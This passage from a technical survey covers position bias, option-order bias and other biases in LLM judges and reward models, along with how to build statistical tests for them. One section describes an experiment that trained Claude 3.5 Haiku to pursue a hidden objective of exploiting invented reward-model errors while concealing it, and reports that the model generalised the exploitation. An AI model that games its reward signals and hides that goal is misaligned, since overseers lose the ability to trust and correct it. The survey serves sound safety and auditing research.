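| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 12.5% | 30.5% | 23% | 1% | 76% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position preference on chat but favored opposite positions on software. Shi and colleagues conclude that the bias of capable judges isn't random variation. GPT-4o supports this well, since its verdicts hardly ever changed when comparisons were repeated. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3 Haiku, which had a repetition stability of 0.89 on MT-Bench. Repetition stability is the average share of the most common verdict over three runs, which can't fall below 0.67 with two options. A value of 0.89 therefore means that about a third of the repeated comparisons didn't get the same verdict all three times.

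Early studies found that judges tended to prefer the first answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported this bias for most judges, and *JudgeLM* (2023) found it in a model trained specifically for judging. Newer studies show that the preference can go either way. When *BayesJudge* (2026) ran the swap test on text summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 pairs to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study with 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of them. A tester therefore has to measure the direction of the bias on the kind of task the judge will be used for.

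### Close pairs and clear ones

An advantage for first place should matter most when the two answers are about equally good. The Bradley–Terry formula can include an order effect, an approach that *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting judges' verdicts, builds on. If $b$ is the bonus for coming first, then

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 + b).$$

Suppose $b = 1$ and each verdict is an independent draw. If the answers are equally good, the first one wins 73% of the time, and the judge picks the same answer in both orders only 39% of the time. If one answer is 3 points better, the judge is consistent 87% of the time with the same bonus. A consistency rate therefore depends on how close the pairs are as well as on the judge. When the judge contradicts itself, it picks either whichever answer comes first or whichever comes second. In this model, the ratio of first-place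 to second-place contradictions is $e^{2b}$, or about 7.4 to 1, and depends only on the bonus.

Shi and colleagues found, as expected, that judges were more consistent when one chatbot's answers were much better than the other's. However, they calculate the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts. They take a chatbot's win rate, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win, and measure how far it is from 50%. A judge that is inconsistent on every pair will produce a win rate of 50%, and so a quality gap of zero, even if one chatbot is far better. Part of the relationship is therefore built into the measure. A gap based on human votes or known answers would avoid this problem.

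### What judging in both orders fixes

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep a preference only if it holds in both (*WebDevJudge*, 2025). Any other result counts as a tie. Each answer comes first once, so neither gains from its position.

Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts doubles the number of judgments and can discard a lot of data. With Claude 3 Haiku on DevBench, the verdict would have stayed the same for only 23% of the pairs. Showing each pair once in a random order requires half as many judgments, and the advantage of position evens out over many pairs, so this may be enough for comparing two chatbots overall. It is less suitable for producing training labels, because individual verdicts can still be wrong.

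Judging in both orders leaves every other bias in place. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be 100% consistent in the swap test. In Han and Kim's study, the combined verdicts still agreed poorly with human votes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the five judges scored between 0.05 and 0.30. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent after a swap but scored only 0.20, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.30. Some of the disagreement is an artefact, because the human votes included no ties, so every tie from a judge counted against it. Each pair also had only one human vote, which may have been careless or idiosyncratic.

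The judges also had preferences that swapping the order of the answers could not remove, because an answer has the same style in either position. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scored Anthropic's chatbots 0.245 higher than the human voters did, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is 0.

### Options listed inside a prompt

Fein and colleagues use the term "position bias" for a different effect, which scalar reward models can have. When a user's prompt contains a list of options, the reward model may score an answer that names the first option higher than one that names the last. The model can favour an option for its place in the list because it reads the whole list along with the single answer it is scoring.

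They tested this in two ways on their four sets of questions. In the multiple-choice version, they moved the correct option from A to B, C and D, and measured how often the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. In the free-text version, they wrote the options into a sentence. For the question about the baker's rolls, the prompt might end "The answer is either 15, 13, 17, or 33" or "The answer is either 13, 17, 33, or 15", and the correct answer is "15" both times. The ranges below cover the four sets:

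| Reward model | Multiple choice: standard deviation of accuracy across A to D (points) | Free text: accuracy gap between first and last place (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 15.0–27.7 | 12.8–37.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.4–17.2 | 3.3–21.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 2.0–9.2 | 2.1–9.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3–10.8 | 2.2–18.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8–7.6 | 0.0–24.3 |

The paper's summary gives the deviations as 2 to 28%, although the lowest value in its detailed results is 0.8%. These are standard deviations, so accuracy at the best and worst positions can differ by much more. For example, accuracies of 60%, 70%, 70% and 80% span 20 points but have a standard deviation of only about 7.

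DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models generally favoured the first over the last. The effect varied greatly by subject. For Skywork's Llama model, the free-text gap was 24.3 points on maths but at most 3.1 on the other three sets. Agreement bias was also strongest on maths, and the reason for both may be that the correct answer has only a small lead there.

The multiple-choice version confounds position with letter. Its answers have the form "The answer is A. 15.", so a reward model's preference for the letter A could look like a preference for the first position. Listing the options in the order D, C, B, A would separate the two. The free-text version avoids the problem because it has no letters.

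LLM judges can also have position bias when they grade one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined judges that grade an answer by choosing from a list of described scores, and found that the order of the list had significant effects across six judges and four datasets.

### Why the two effects need separate probes

A scalar reward model always passes the swap test because it scores each answer separately. If a developer had a single probe category called "position", this result could hide a 24-point gap between the first and last options in a prompt. Developers should therefore use the swap test only for scorers that read two answers together, and option-order probes for any scorer whose input contains a list.

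The risks in training differ too. A policy can't learn to exploit a preference for the first or second answer in a comparison, because it doesn't control the order, although the preference can still corrupt the labels. It does control which option it recommends. If a user asks whether to take the train, the bus or the car, a policy trained against a scorer that favours the first option listed could learn to recommend the train. Fein and colleagues say that policies might learn such habits, but they didn't train one to test this.

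An LLM judge that compares two answers to a multiple-choice question can have both biases at once. To separate them, a tester should swap the answers while keeping the options fixed, then reorder the options while keeping the answers fixed. Labeling the answers 1 and 2 also helps, since a verdict of "A" could otherwise refer to an answer or an option.

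## Turning a catalogue of biases into a set of tests

A developer with a new reward model can't repeat every experiment on length, tone, agreement, formatting, self-praise and position. It is more practical to keep a list of suspected biases, write a standard test for each, and run all the tests before training a policy. The results depend heavily on which biases are on the list. Researchers have published lists for different purposes, and one consists of faults that nobody has found in a real reward model.

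### Lists made for different purposes

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe 52 reward-model errors in detail, but they invented every one for an experiment at Anthropic. The other lists in this table rest on at least some testing of real reward models:

| List | Entries | Purpose | Evidence from real reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Length, agreement, confidence, model style, answer order | Measure biases and sort them by whether a simple correction works | Tests on five reward models |
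| *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* | Five countable features of style | Correct a trained reward model (CIRM) | Earlier studies and the paper's own experiments |
| He and colleagues | Six mechanisms, such as redundant elaboration | Build data for retraining | 50 answer pairs scored by one reward model |
| Wang and colleagues | 17 narrow features, each tied to a topic | Find biases that nobody had listed | Matched pairs on one reward model, which confirmed 10 |
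| Marks and colleagues | 52 errors | Give a language model a hidden objective | None |

Lists of biases made for correction can also help testers. Each CIRM feature comes with a simple count, so a program can confirm that a rewrite changed the intended feature. He and colleagues describe their mechanisms as more concrete and directional than "length" or "confidence", which makes them easier to turn into tests. But 50 pairs from one reward model are weak evidence of which mechanisms matter in another. *BiasReducer* also starts from a fixed list of attributes, but it estimates which ones matter most for each new dataset.

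The experiment's documents falsely present its invented errors as the findings of an Oxford study of more than 500 reward models, replicated by other laboratories. Those documents are now public, so anyone who compiles a list of biases from the web, or asks a language model for one, could mistake the invented errors for real ones. Real reward models penalised answers that exploited these errors, so Marks and colleagues left those models out of their training signal.

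### An experiment with 52 invented errors

Marks and colleagues wanted a language model with a known hidden objective, so that teams of auditors could practise finding it. The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even if users would dislike it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages:

1. The model trained on 522,670 synthetic documents that described the errors. For example, reward models supposedly favour recipes with chocolate, Python code with variable names like `totalSum`, and needless decimals, as in "August has 31.0 days".
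2. It learned to imitate about 74,000 answers, many of which exploited 47 of the errors. The researchers removed every example in which any of the other five could have applied.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for exploiting the 47 errors and penalised it heavily for mentioning reward-model errors. Exploiting the other five earned nothing.

The researchers then measured how often the model exploited an error in answers where that error could apply:

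| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 points. The original model's rates aren't zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

The rate for the held-out errors more than doubled, although no stage of training rewarded them. The model seems to have used what it had read about reward models, because it exploited the errors much less when the researchers skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training. Several held-out errors involve adding odd remarks to answers, such as telling the user to call the emergency services at the end of an answer about law, but a general habit of adding such remarks probably does not explain the whole increase. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out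 errors gave similar results.

The model also acted on reward-model errors that it first encountered in a prompt. The researchers gave it several news articles and asked about one of them. A different article reported a new error, such as a preference for code blocks. After the full training, the model adopted the new behaviour more often in this case than when the article described the preferences of mathematicians or academic reviewers.

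In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. They replaced the second and third stages with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They tested ten errors with 100 prompts each. DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out errors more, so the main result isn't limited to one model or training method.

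In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found that imitation alone did not generalise to the held-out errors, whereas in the original study the rate had already risen from 20% to 34% after imitation. The two studies used different models and different example answers, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

The two studies show that a policy that has read about a scorer's errors can exploit them without ever having been rewarded for doing so, if training has rewarded it for exploiting other errors. Neither study measures a bias in a reward model.

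The audit shows how hard it is to reconstruct a list of errors from a model's behaviour. Three teams with access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the documents, the fastest in 90 minutes. A fourth team could only chat with the model. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and had not found the cause.

### From a suspicion to a probe category

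The following steps turn a listed bias into a probe category. The example is one that Wang and colleagues confirmed in Skywork-V2-8B. In answers to questions about the assistant's own consciousness, adding brief bracketed explanations of technical terms raised the score by 1.47 to 2.16 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the versions with brackets only 26 to 39% of the time. In one pair, the rewriter added "(software algorithm)" after "computer program".

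1. *State the suspected bias.* The wording should be narrow enough that two people would agree on which answers have the feature. "Too technical" is too vague, but "explains technical terms in brackets" will do.
2. *Predict the direction.* If the tester expects a higher score, a one-sided test is more sensitive. If the bias could go either way, as with length, the test has to be two-sided.
3. *Write the rewrite rule.* It states what to add and what to leave alone. Tester beware of borrowed prompts: a template in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) tells the rewriter to change one attribute and nothing else, but also to make the answer better. An improved answer deserves a higher score, so that second instruction would ruin a bias probe.
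4. *Choose the prompts.* They should be ones for which the feature clearly doesn't help. A user who asks for a short answer in plain words has little use for "(software algorithm)".
5. *Add controls.* These include a neutral rewrite and a version with equally long brackets that explain nothing.
6. *Pick a measure.* The average score gap suits most scalar reward models.
7. *Set the failure threshold.* The tester should do this before seeing any scores.

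The finished entry looks like this:

| Suspected bias | Direction | Rewrite rule | Prompts | Controls | Measure | Failure threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of technical terms in brackets | Higher score | Add two or three brief explanations in brackets; change no other words | 240 questions that ask for a short, plain answer | Neutral rewrite; equally long empty brackets such as "(as noted)"; a second rewriter | Mean score gap over the neutral rewrite | Lower end of the 95% interval is above 5% of the model's usual gap between good and bad answers |

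A test's result can depend on the choice of prompts. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 of their topics, the effect ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. The simple average over the 20 topics is only about 0.07 points, so a test that pooled them would have missed a large effect on most topics. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of prompt.

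The threshold is relative because reward models use very different scales. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two of them on RewardBench pairs. The average gap between the better and the worse answer was 4.5 to 9.4 points for a Skywork model, depending on the type of question, but 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A fixed threshold of 0.3 points would be reasonable for the Skywork model, but ArmoRM would almost never fail a test that used it.

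The 5% threshold is a judgement, and a developer who plans to optimise hard against the scorer might choose a lower one. But some threshold is needed because a large enough sample makes even a trivial gap statistically significant.

A test can also be inconclusive. Suppose the usual gap is 6.4 points, which makes the threshold 0.32, and the margin of error is ±0.19. The reward model fails if the measured gap is above 0.51 and passes if it is below 0.13. A gap between those values is inconclusive, and the tester needs more pairs.

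### Five default categories in reward-lens

A ready-made set of tests already exists in reward-lens, an open-source library that Nadaf released mainly for studying the internal workings of reward models. Its "hacking detector" scores matched pairs in five default categories and reports Cohen's $d$, the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. A negative value means that the reward model penalises the second version in the table. These are the published results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM:

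| Category | Versions compared | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Same content at normal length, and at 3–4 times the length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | Hedged, and authoritative | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | Plain prose, and Markdown | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | Honest correction, and flattering agreement with a false claim | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
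| Repetition | One statement, and the same fact three times | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Most of these values are far larger in magnitude than 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect, mainly because the samples are tiny. With two pairs, $d$ depends mostly on how similar the two gaps are. Suppose one reward model lowers the score by 1.0 and 1.2 points, and another lowers it by 1.0 and 3.0. The second penalises the feature more, but its $d$ is about −1.4, compared with −7.8 for the first. A single pair has no spread, so the formula divides by zero and produces the infinite values. None of the finite Skywork results, including −5.82, differs significantly from zero by an ordinary t-test.

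The opposite signs for confidence and formatting may still reflect a real difference between the models. ArmoRM also favoured high confidence ratings in Leng and colleagues' experiments. But in RM-Bench, a 2024 Skywork model built on the same Llama model strongly favoured long, formatted answers, the reverse of the result here.

The sycophancy category combines agreement, flattery and a false claim, so a reward model that simply scores true statements higher will appear to penalize sycophancy. More pairs wouldn't fix this, so a tester would have to split the category into separate entries.

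Nadaf acknowledges these limits, calling the default pairs "diagnostic, not statistical" and asking users to supply at least 30 pairs per category with bootstrap intervals. To compute a bootstrap interval, a program draws a random sample from the original pairs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates $d$. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only two pairs, half of these samples would contain the same pair twice and give an infinite $d$.

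Thirty pairs is a minimum. If the true $d$ is 0.5, a two-sided test with 30 pairs will detect it about 75% of the time. A tester needs about 200 pairs to detect a $d$ of 0.2 with 80% probability.

### False alarms

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, a test of a reward model with no bias has a 5% chance of reporting one. Six categories on five reward models make 30 tests. If the tests are independent and none of the biases is real, the chance of at least one false alarm is

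$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79,$$

and the average number of false alarms is 1.5.

The tests probably aren't independent. Three of the five models on Fein and colleagues' panel shared their training, and a tester may reuse the same base answers in several categories. This usually makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than 79%, but the average number of false alarms stays at 1.5, so they tend to come in groups. For example, one faulty rewrite could make all three Skywork models appear biased.

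The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 30 tests then needs a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. A tester who uses confidence intervals instead of p-values would replace the 95% intervals with 99.8% ones.

This correction makes the tests miss more real biases. With 30 pairs and a true $d$ of 0.5, the chance of detecting a bias falls from about 75% to about 26%. A tester who plans to use the correction therefore needs more pairs.

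The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported biases, not the chance of having any. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, such as 5%. The tests with the $k$ smallest p-values then count as findings. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

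Here is an invented example with 30 tests, of which 24 have p-values above 0.05. The other six are:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 0.0070 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0017 |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0017 |

Without a correction, the tester would report six biases. With Bonferroni, the tester would report two, and with Benjamini–Hochberg, five. The fourth-smallest p-value is slightly above its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the tester would still report that bias because the fifth-smallest is below its own limit.

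Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, when the tester will re-examine each finding anyway. Bonferroni is better when a single false alarm would have serious consequences, such as the developer retraining the reward model. Wang and colleagues chose Bonferroni for this reason, though they admit it may be too conservative.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A fixed list is limited to biases that someone has thought of. The best available way to find others is the automated search that found the triple-space bias. Wang and colleagues ran it in three phases for each of their 20 topics.

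To generate candidates for the search, the researchers show a language model several answers to the same prompt with their scores and ask it to suggest features that might explain the differences. They first reverse the scores, so the best-scoring answers look like the worst, to steer the model toward undesirable features. They don't mention reward-model bias, because the model might then repeat biases from published papers. After merging similar suggestions, they keep 64.

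Next, in the mutation stage, the program measures each candidate on a small batch of prompts and keeps the 16 that best combine a high score from the reward model with a low win rate from the judge. A language model then writes four variations of each. After four rounds, the search has tried 320 candidates for the topic, and ten remain.

Mutation can reveal a bias that the first phase missed. The triple-space bias, for example, descended from a candidate about typing errors, which the reward model penalised. A search that immediately discarded every candidate with a negative score would not have found it. In a comparison of three versions of the search, the one with the most rounds of mutation did best, although the researchers ran each version only once.

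Finally, the researchers validate the surviving candidates on new prompts with three rewriters. The new prompts are essential because there are 6,400 candidates (320 for each of 20 topics), and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 320 false alarms even if none had any effect. After validation and a manual check, 17 candidates from seven topics remained.

The researchers then tested these 17 on a last set of unseen prompts, which confirmed ten. Of the other seven, two failed for the reward model, three for the judge and two for both. The most striking failure was a preference for long, multi-sentence bullets in ideas for TikTok videos. These bullets raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini was the rewriter, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two rewriters. If the researchers had used only GPT-5 mini, this would have been the largest bias in the study.

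#### Biases the search can miss

To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a reward model's scores, favouring Markdown headers, lists and openings such as "Sure". They added random noise and checked whether the search's first phase suggested the right feature. It often did, even when the noise was much stronger than the planted bias.

Detection depended more on how often the feature appeared in the sampled answers, and it worked best when a good share of them had the feature and a good share didn't. If no answer has the feature, the language model can't detect it. These results come from only ten runs per condition. They also cover only the first phase, so they don't measure how many biases the complete search would miss.

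The researchers conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and widespread biases. That is plausible for features that appear in ordinary answers. But the search found nothing on 13 topics, and the researchers don't claim that those topics are free of biases. They told it to avoid features that require major changes to an answer, which makes it poor at finding a length bias. It also discards any bias that the judge shares.

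A fixed list can therefore cover broad features such as length and agreement, for which careful probes already exist, while an automated search adds narrower ones. Each confirmed finding from the search can become a new entry on the list. So far, the researchers have applied the search only to Skywork's V2 models, mainly because of the cost of the judge.

### Training against the list

Once a list of biases is public, developers can train their reward models to pass tests based on it. He et al. turned their six mechanisms into training data and fine-tuned three reward models on it. They report that the models became more robust to these features, most clearly FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B.

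Training a reward model on a test's own templates can be worthwhile, but it makes the test results harder to interpret. Suppose a developer trains a model on the hedging template "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". The model may learn to ignore that phrase and still penalise "I could be wrong about this". It would then pass the published test while keeping most of its bias.

To detect this, a tester can hold out both new wordings of a bias and whole categories of bias. New wordings show whether the reward model has learned more than a phrase. Categories that the developer left out of training show whether the improvement extends to other biases, or whether one of them has grown worse, as the preference for lists did in OffsetBias. Marks and colleagues held out five of their 52 errors for a similar reason, since only those five could show that the model had learned something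 general. With just six categories, a tester could hold out each in turn.

After any training to correct a bias, tests for that bias should be two-sided. A one-sided test for a preference for long answers can't detect a reward model that now penalises them too heavily.

Policies can also learn from a public list, since papers about reward-model biases end up in language models' training data. In the main experiment of Marks and colleagues, training on documents about the errors made little difference until later training rewarded the model for exploiting some of those errors. But each document began with a special marker that kept its content separate from ordinary conversation, and when the researchers left the marker out, training on the documents alone increased exploitation. Ordinary web pages have no such marker, although half a million documents about one study is far more text than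 a few papers would provide.

Developers can reduce both problems by publishing the categories and rewrite rules, keeping the exact prompts and wordings private, and writing new ones for each reward model. Outsiders would then find it harder to check a developer's results, unless an independent tester held the private set.

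## How stable the biases are across model families

A tester who has a list of biases found in older reward models needs to know how many of those results apply to a new one. If every reward model had the same biases, the tester could skip most of the testing. But "the same" could mean that a bias is present in most models, that it has the same sign across them, or that it has a similar size.

### Presence, sign and size

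Each of these claims would save the tester a different kind of work:

- *Presence.* If most reward models have a bias, it belongs on the list of tests.
- *Sign.* If the feature also moves the score in the same direction in most models, the tester can predict the result and run a one-sided test.
- *Size.* If the effect is about equally large too, the tester can reuse a sample size or a correction from another model.

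To find out why two reward models differ, a tester has to compare models that share something. The panel of Fein and colleagues allows three such comparisons: the three Skywork models with one another (same training recipe), Skywork's Llama model with AllenAI's (same starting model), and DeBERTa with the four newer models.

The comparison of old and new models is the weakest because everything else changes along with age. DeBERTa is also a much worse scorer. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, it gave the better answers an average score of 0.514 and the worse ones 0.509. Its accuracy was 26.4%, while that of the other four models ranged from 69.8% to 89.4%. A difference between DeBERTa and the rest may therefore reflect competence more than age.

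Comparing the size of a bias across models also requires a common unit, because reward models score on different scales. On the same benchmark, the average gap between better and worse answers was 2.8 points for the AllenAI model and 20.2 for one of the Skywork models. Changes in accuracy are easier to compare than changes in score.

### Five biases in five reward models

The table below puts the results of Fein and colleagues side by side. The first four columns are in percentage points of accuracy:

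| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Agreement | Option order | Model style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +34.2 | −9.4 | +23.5 | −23.3 | ±0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | +27.1 | +9.6 | ±0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | +19.6 | +5.8 | ±0.09 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | +20.1 | +7.3 | ±0.11 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | +57.9 | +7.7 | ±0.08 |

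The length and hedging columns give the change in accuracy when the correct answer is wordy or contains a hedge. For option order, a plus sign means the model favours the first option in the prompt over the last, and the number is the average gap over the four question sets in the free-text version. The paper reports these gaps without signs, so the signs here come from its description of each model's overall preference. The style column gives the average size of the correlation between a reward model's scores and the styles of ten language models, so it has no single sign.

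The agreement column shows how much more often the correct answer ranks first after a correct suggestion than after a wrong one. This difference would be negative for a scorer that always contradicted the user, whereas the published rate of agreement with wrong suggestions can't fall below zero and would make every model look biased in the same direction. The AllenAI model ranked the correct answer first 99.6% of the time after a correct suggestion. After a wrong suggestion, it sided with the user 58.3% of the time, so it ranked the correct answer first at most 41.7% of the time, a difference of at least 57.9 points.

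All five biases appear in all five models. The hedging and agreement biases have the same sign in every model, but the length and option-order biases have one sign in DeBERTa and the other in the four newer models. The sizes of the biases are much less stable than their signs. Among the newer models, the length penalty and the effect of agreement each vary by a factor of about 3, though the hedging penalty varies by a factor of only 1.4.

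Agreement among the five models is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the models come from only three developers. If the sign of a bias were a coin toss for each developer, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and the two behind the four newer models would agree half the time. The length penalty those four models share is therefore very weak evidence about any other model. The evidence on hedging extends beyond this panel, since the two scorers that Leng and colleagues tested also favoured high confidence.

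#### Starting model or training

Subtracting one row of the table from another gives a rough idea of what drives the sizes:

| Bias | Same training, Llama 8B or Qwen 8B | Same Llama model, Skywork or AllenAI training | Same training, Qwen 8B or Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6.4 | 17.5 | 2.1 |
| Hedging | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Agreement | 0.5 | 37.8 | 7.5 |
| Option order | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |

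Changing the training affected the length and agreement biases far more than changing the starting model. The old model's results on these two biases may therefore be a fair guide for a developer who plans to train a new reward model on the same dataset. However, each figure compares only two trained models, and the panel includes no recipe trained twice from different random starts, so it isn't clear how much of a 5-point difference is chance.

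Option-order bias looks stable in this table only because the table averages over subjects. The two models built on Llama had their largest gaps on grade-school maths (24.3 and 18.2 points) and small ones on BigBench (0.0 and 7.4). The two built on Qwen had smaller gaps on maths (4.4 and 7.5) than on BigBench (21.1 and 9.5). The starting model may therefore affect where this bias appears. The pattern doesn't hold in the multiple-choice version of the test, so it could easily be a coincidence.

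#### A sign that depends on the test

The sign of a model's length bias can change with the type of prompt. All three Skywork models penalised wordy answers in the maths test, but on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts their scores had weak positive correlations with length, from 0.07 to 0.13. Only DeBERTa (positive) and the AllenAI model (negative) had the same sign in both.

Pooling answers from many prompts can also make reward models appear to share a bias when they do not. On RewardBench 2, the pooled correlation between length and score was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.27 to 0.61. A tester who saw only those numbers would conclude that all reward models favour long answers.

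### Twenty-six reward models and ten perturbations

Five models are too few to show what "most" reward models do. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26: 21 scalar reward models, three language models acting as judges and two models trained with DPO. It took prompts from RM-Bench, each with a better and a worse answer, and made ten kinds of changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Five alter the prompt to mimic careless users, and five alter the answers to mimic differences between chatbots.

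The measure is the scorer's confidence in the better answer, $M = \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$. For example, if the change cuts the better answer's lead from 2.5 points to 1.0, confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.73, a loss of 0.19. The effect size is Cohen's $d$, calculated from these losses.

To test whether the average loss could be chance, Zang and colleagues use a permutation test. If a change has no systematic effect, a loss of 0.19 is no more likely than a gain of 0.19. A program therefore flips the sign of each loss at random, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the random versions give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

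$$\hat p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

With 999 repeats and $c = 4$, the p-value is 0.005. This method doesn't require the losses to follow a bell curve, and for most of the models they didn't.

Ten tests per model would produce false alarms, so the researchers adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Their version divides each test's significance threshold by $w$, the estimated probability that the change has no effect. If $w$ is 0.5, the threshold doubles. This makes the procedure more sensitive when many effects in a group of tests seem to be real.

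A scorer counts as unsuitable for a kind of input if the loss is significant and larger than a margin $m$. There is no default margin, because the tolerable loss depends on the use.

#### Which perturbations did the damage

These are the numbers of models with a significant loss of confidence on the chat questions, counted from the paper's detailed results:

| Change to the prompt | Models (of 26) | Change to both answers | Models (of 26) |
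|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | 2 | Longer and more detailed | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | Markdown structure | 9 |
| Random username at the end | 12 | Synonyms for key words | 20 |
| Random web link at the end | 13 | Translation | 22 |
| Typing errors | 11 | Translation, length and Markdown together | 11 |

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models fail on both kinds of change, but their detailed results show only 15 that fail at least one answer test and at least one prompt test. Another seven fail only answer tests, and the remaining four have no significant losses.

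They also conclude that changing the answers poses a greater systemic risk than changing the prompt. The totals support this, with 66 failures for answer changes and 41 for prompt changes, each out of a possible 130. But synonyms and translation account for 42 of the 66. The other three answer changes have a failure rate of 31%, practically the same as the 32% for prompt changes. Longer answers and Markdown, the two changes closest to the biases on a standard list, did less damage than a random web link.

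The synonym result may not reflect a fault in the scorers, because wrong chat answers in RM-Bench can differ from right ones by a single term. Replacing key words with synonyms could blur that difference, and a good scorer should then become less confident. Translation could blur it too.

Nearly all models fail on translation, but most models' weaknesses on the other eight changes are highly idiosyncratic. For example, a failure on usernames does little to predict whether a model also fails on Markdown.

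The significance marks also need some caution. One Skywork model based on Gemma had an effect size of 0.19 for longer answers that was not marked as significant, while Qwen3 8B had an effect of 0.11 for synonyms that was. On the same set of questions, the larger effect should have the smaller p-value. The adapted correction may explain this, since it can be more lenient on a model with many other failures, but that means the counts partly reflect the procedure.

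#### Lost confidence and preference

A failure in this audit shows that a scorer has become less able to distinguish between the two answers, not that it is biased in the sense of preferring a feature. As in *reWordBench*, the changes apply to both answers alike, so the audit would not detect an equal bonus for both.

Longer answers lowered confidence in 13 of the models and raised it in the other 13, so the direction of the effect was not stable across models. The test is one-sided and does not detect increases, even large ones. The largest increase was in Skywork's V2 Llama model, with an effect size of −0.38 for longer answers and −0.49 for Markdown.

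The list includes three generations of Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which makes them a good test of what changes with training. Confidence fell in all three when the prompt contained a username, a web link or typing errors. With Markdown, it fell in the first two generations (effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.26) but rose in the third, V2.

The V2 model built on Qwen3 8B had no significant losses from any of the prompt changes, while its Llama counterpart had three. Some of the weakness to noisy prompts may therefore come from Llama, although two other reward models with Llama bases, ArmoRM and URM, passed all of the prompt tests. The Qwen3 and Llama versions of V2 both failed on synonyms and translation.

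The results also vary by subject, so an audit on one subject is a poor guide to another. Models were fairly robust on maths and code but lost much more confidence on chat and safety questions. One model, FsfairX, did exceptionally well on code and badly on safety. Across models, the correlation between losses from prompt changes and losses from answer changes was 0.90 on requests that a chatbot should refuse, 0.47 on chat, and not significant on maths.

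The audit seems to measure differences that affect trained policies. Zang and colleagues picked five models with low losses and five with high ones, and trained two policies against each, one on clean data and one on altered data. The worse the reward model's audit result, the less often the second policy beat the first (a rank correlation of −0.88). The ordinary change in accuracy barely predicted this (−0.26). The sample has only ten models, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation. Still, a developer who relied on another reward model's audit would have missed these differences.

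### Why reward models might share a bias

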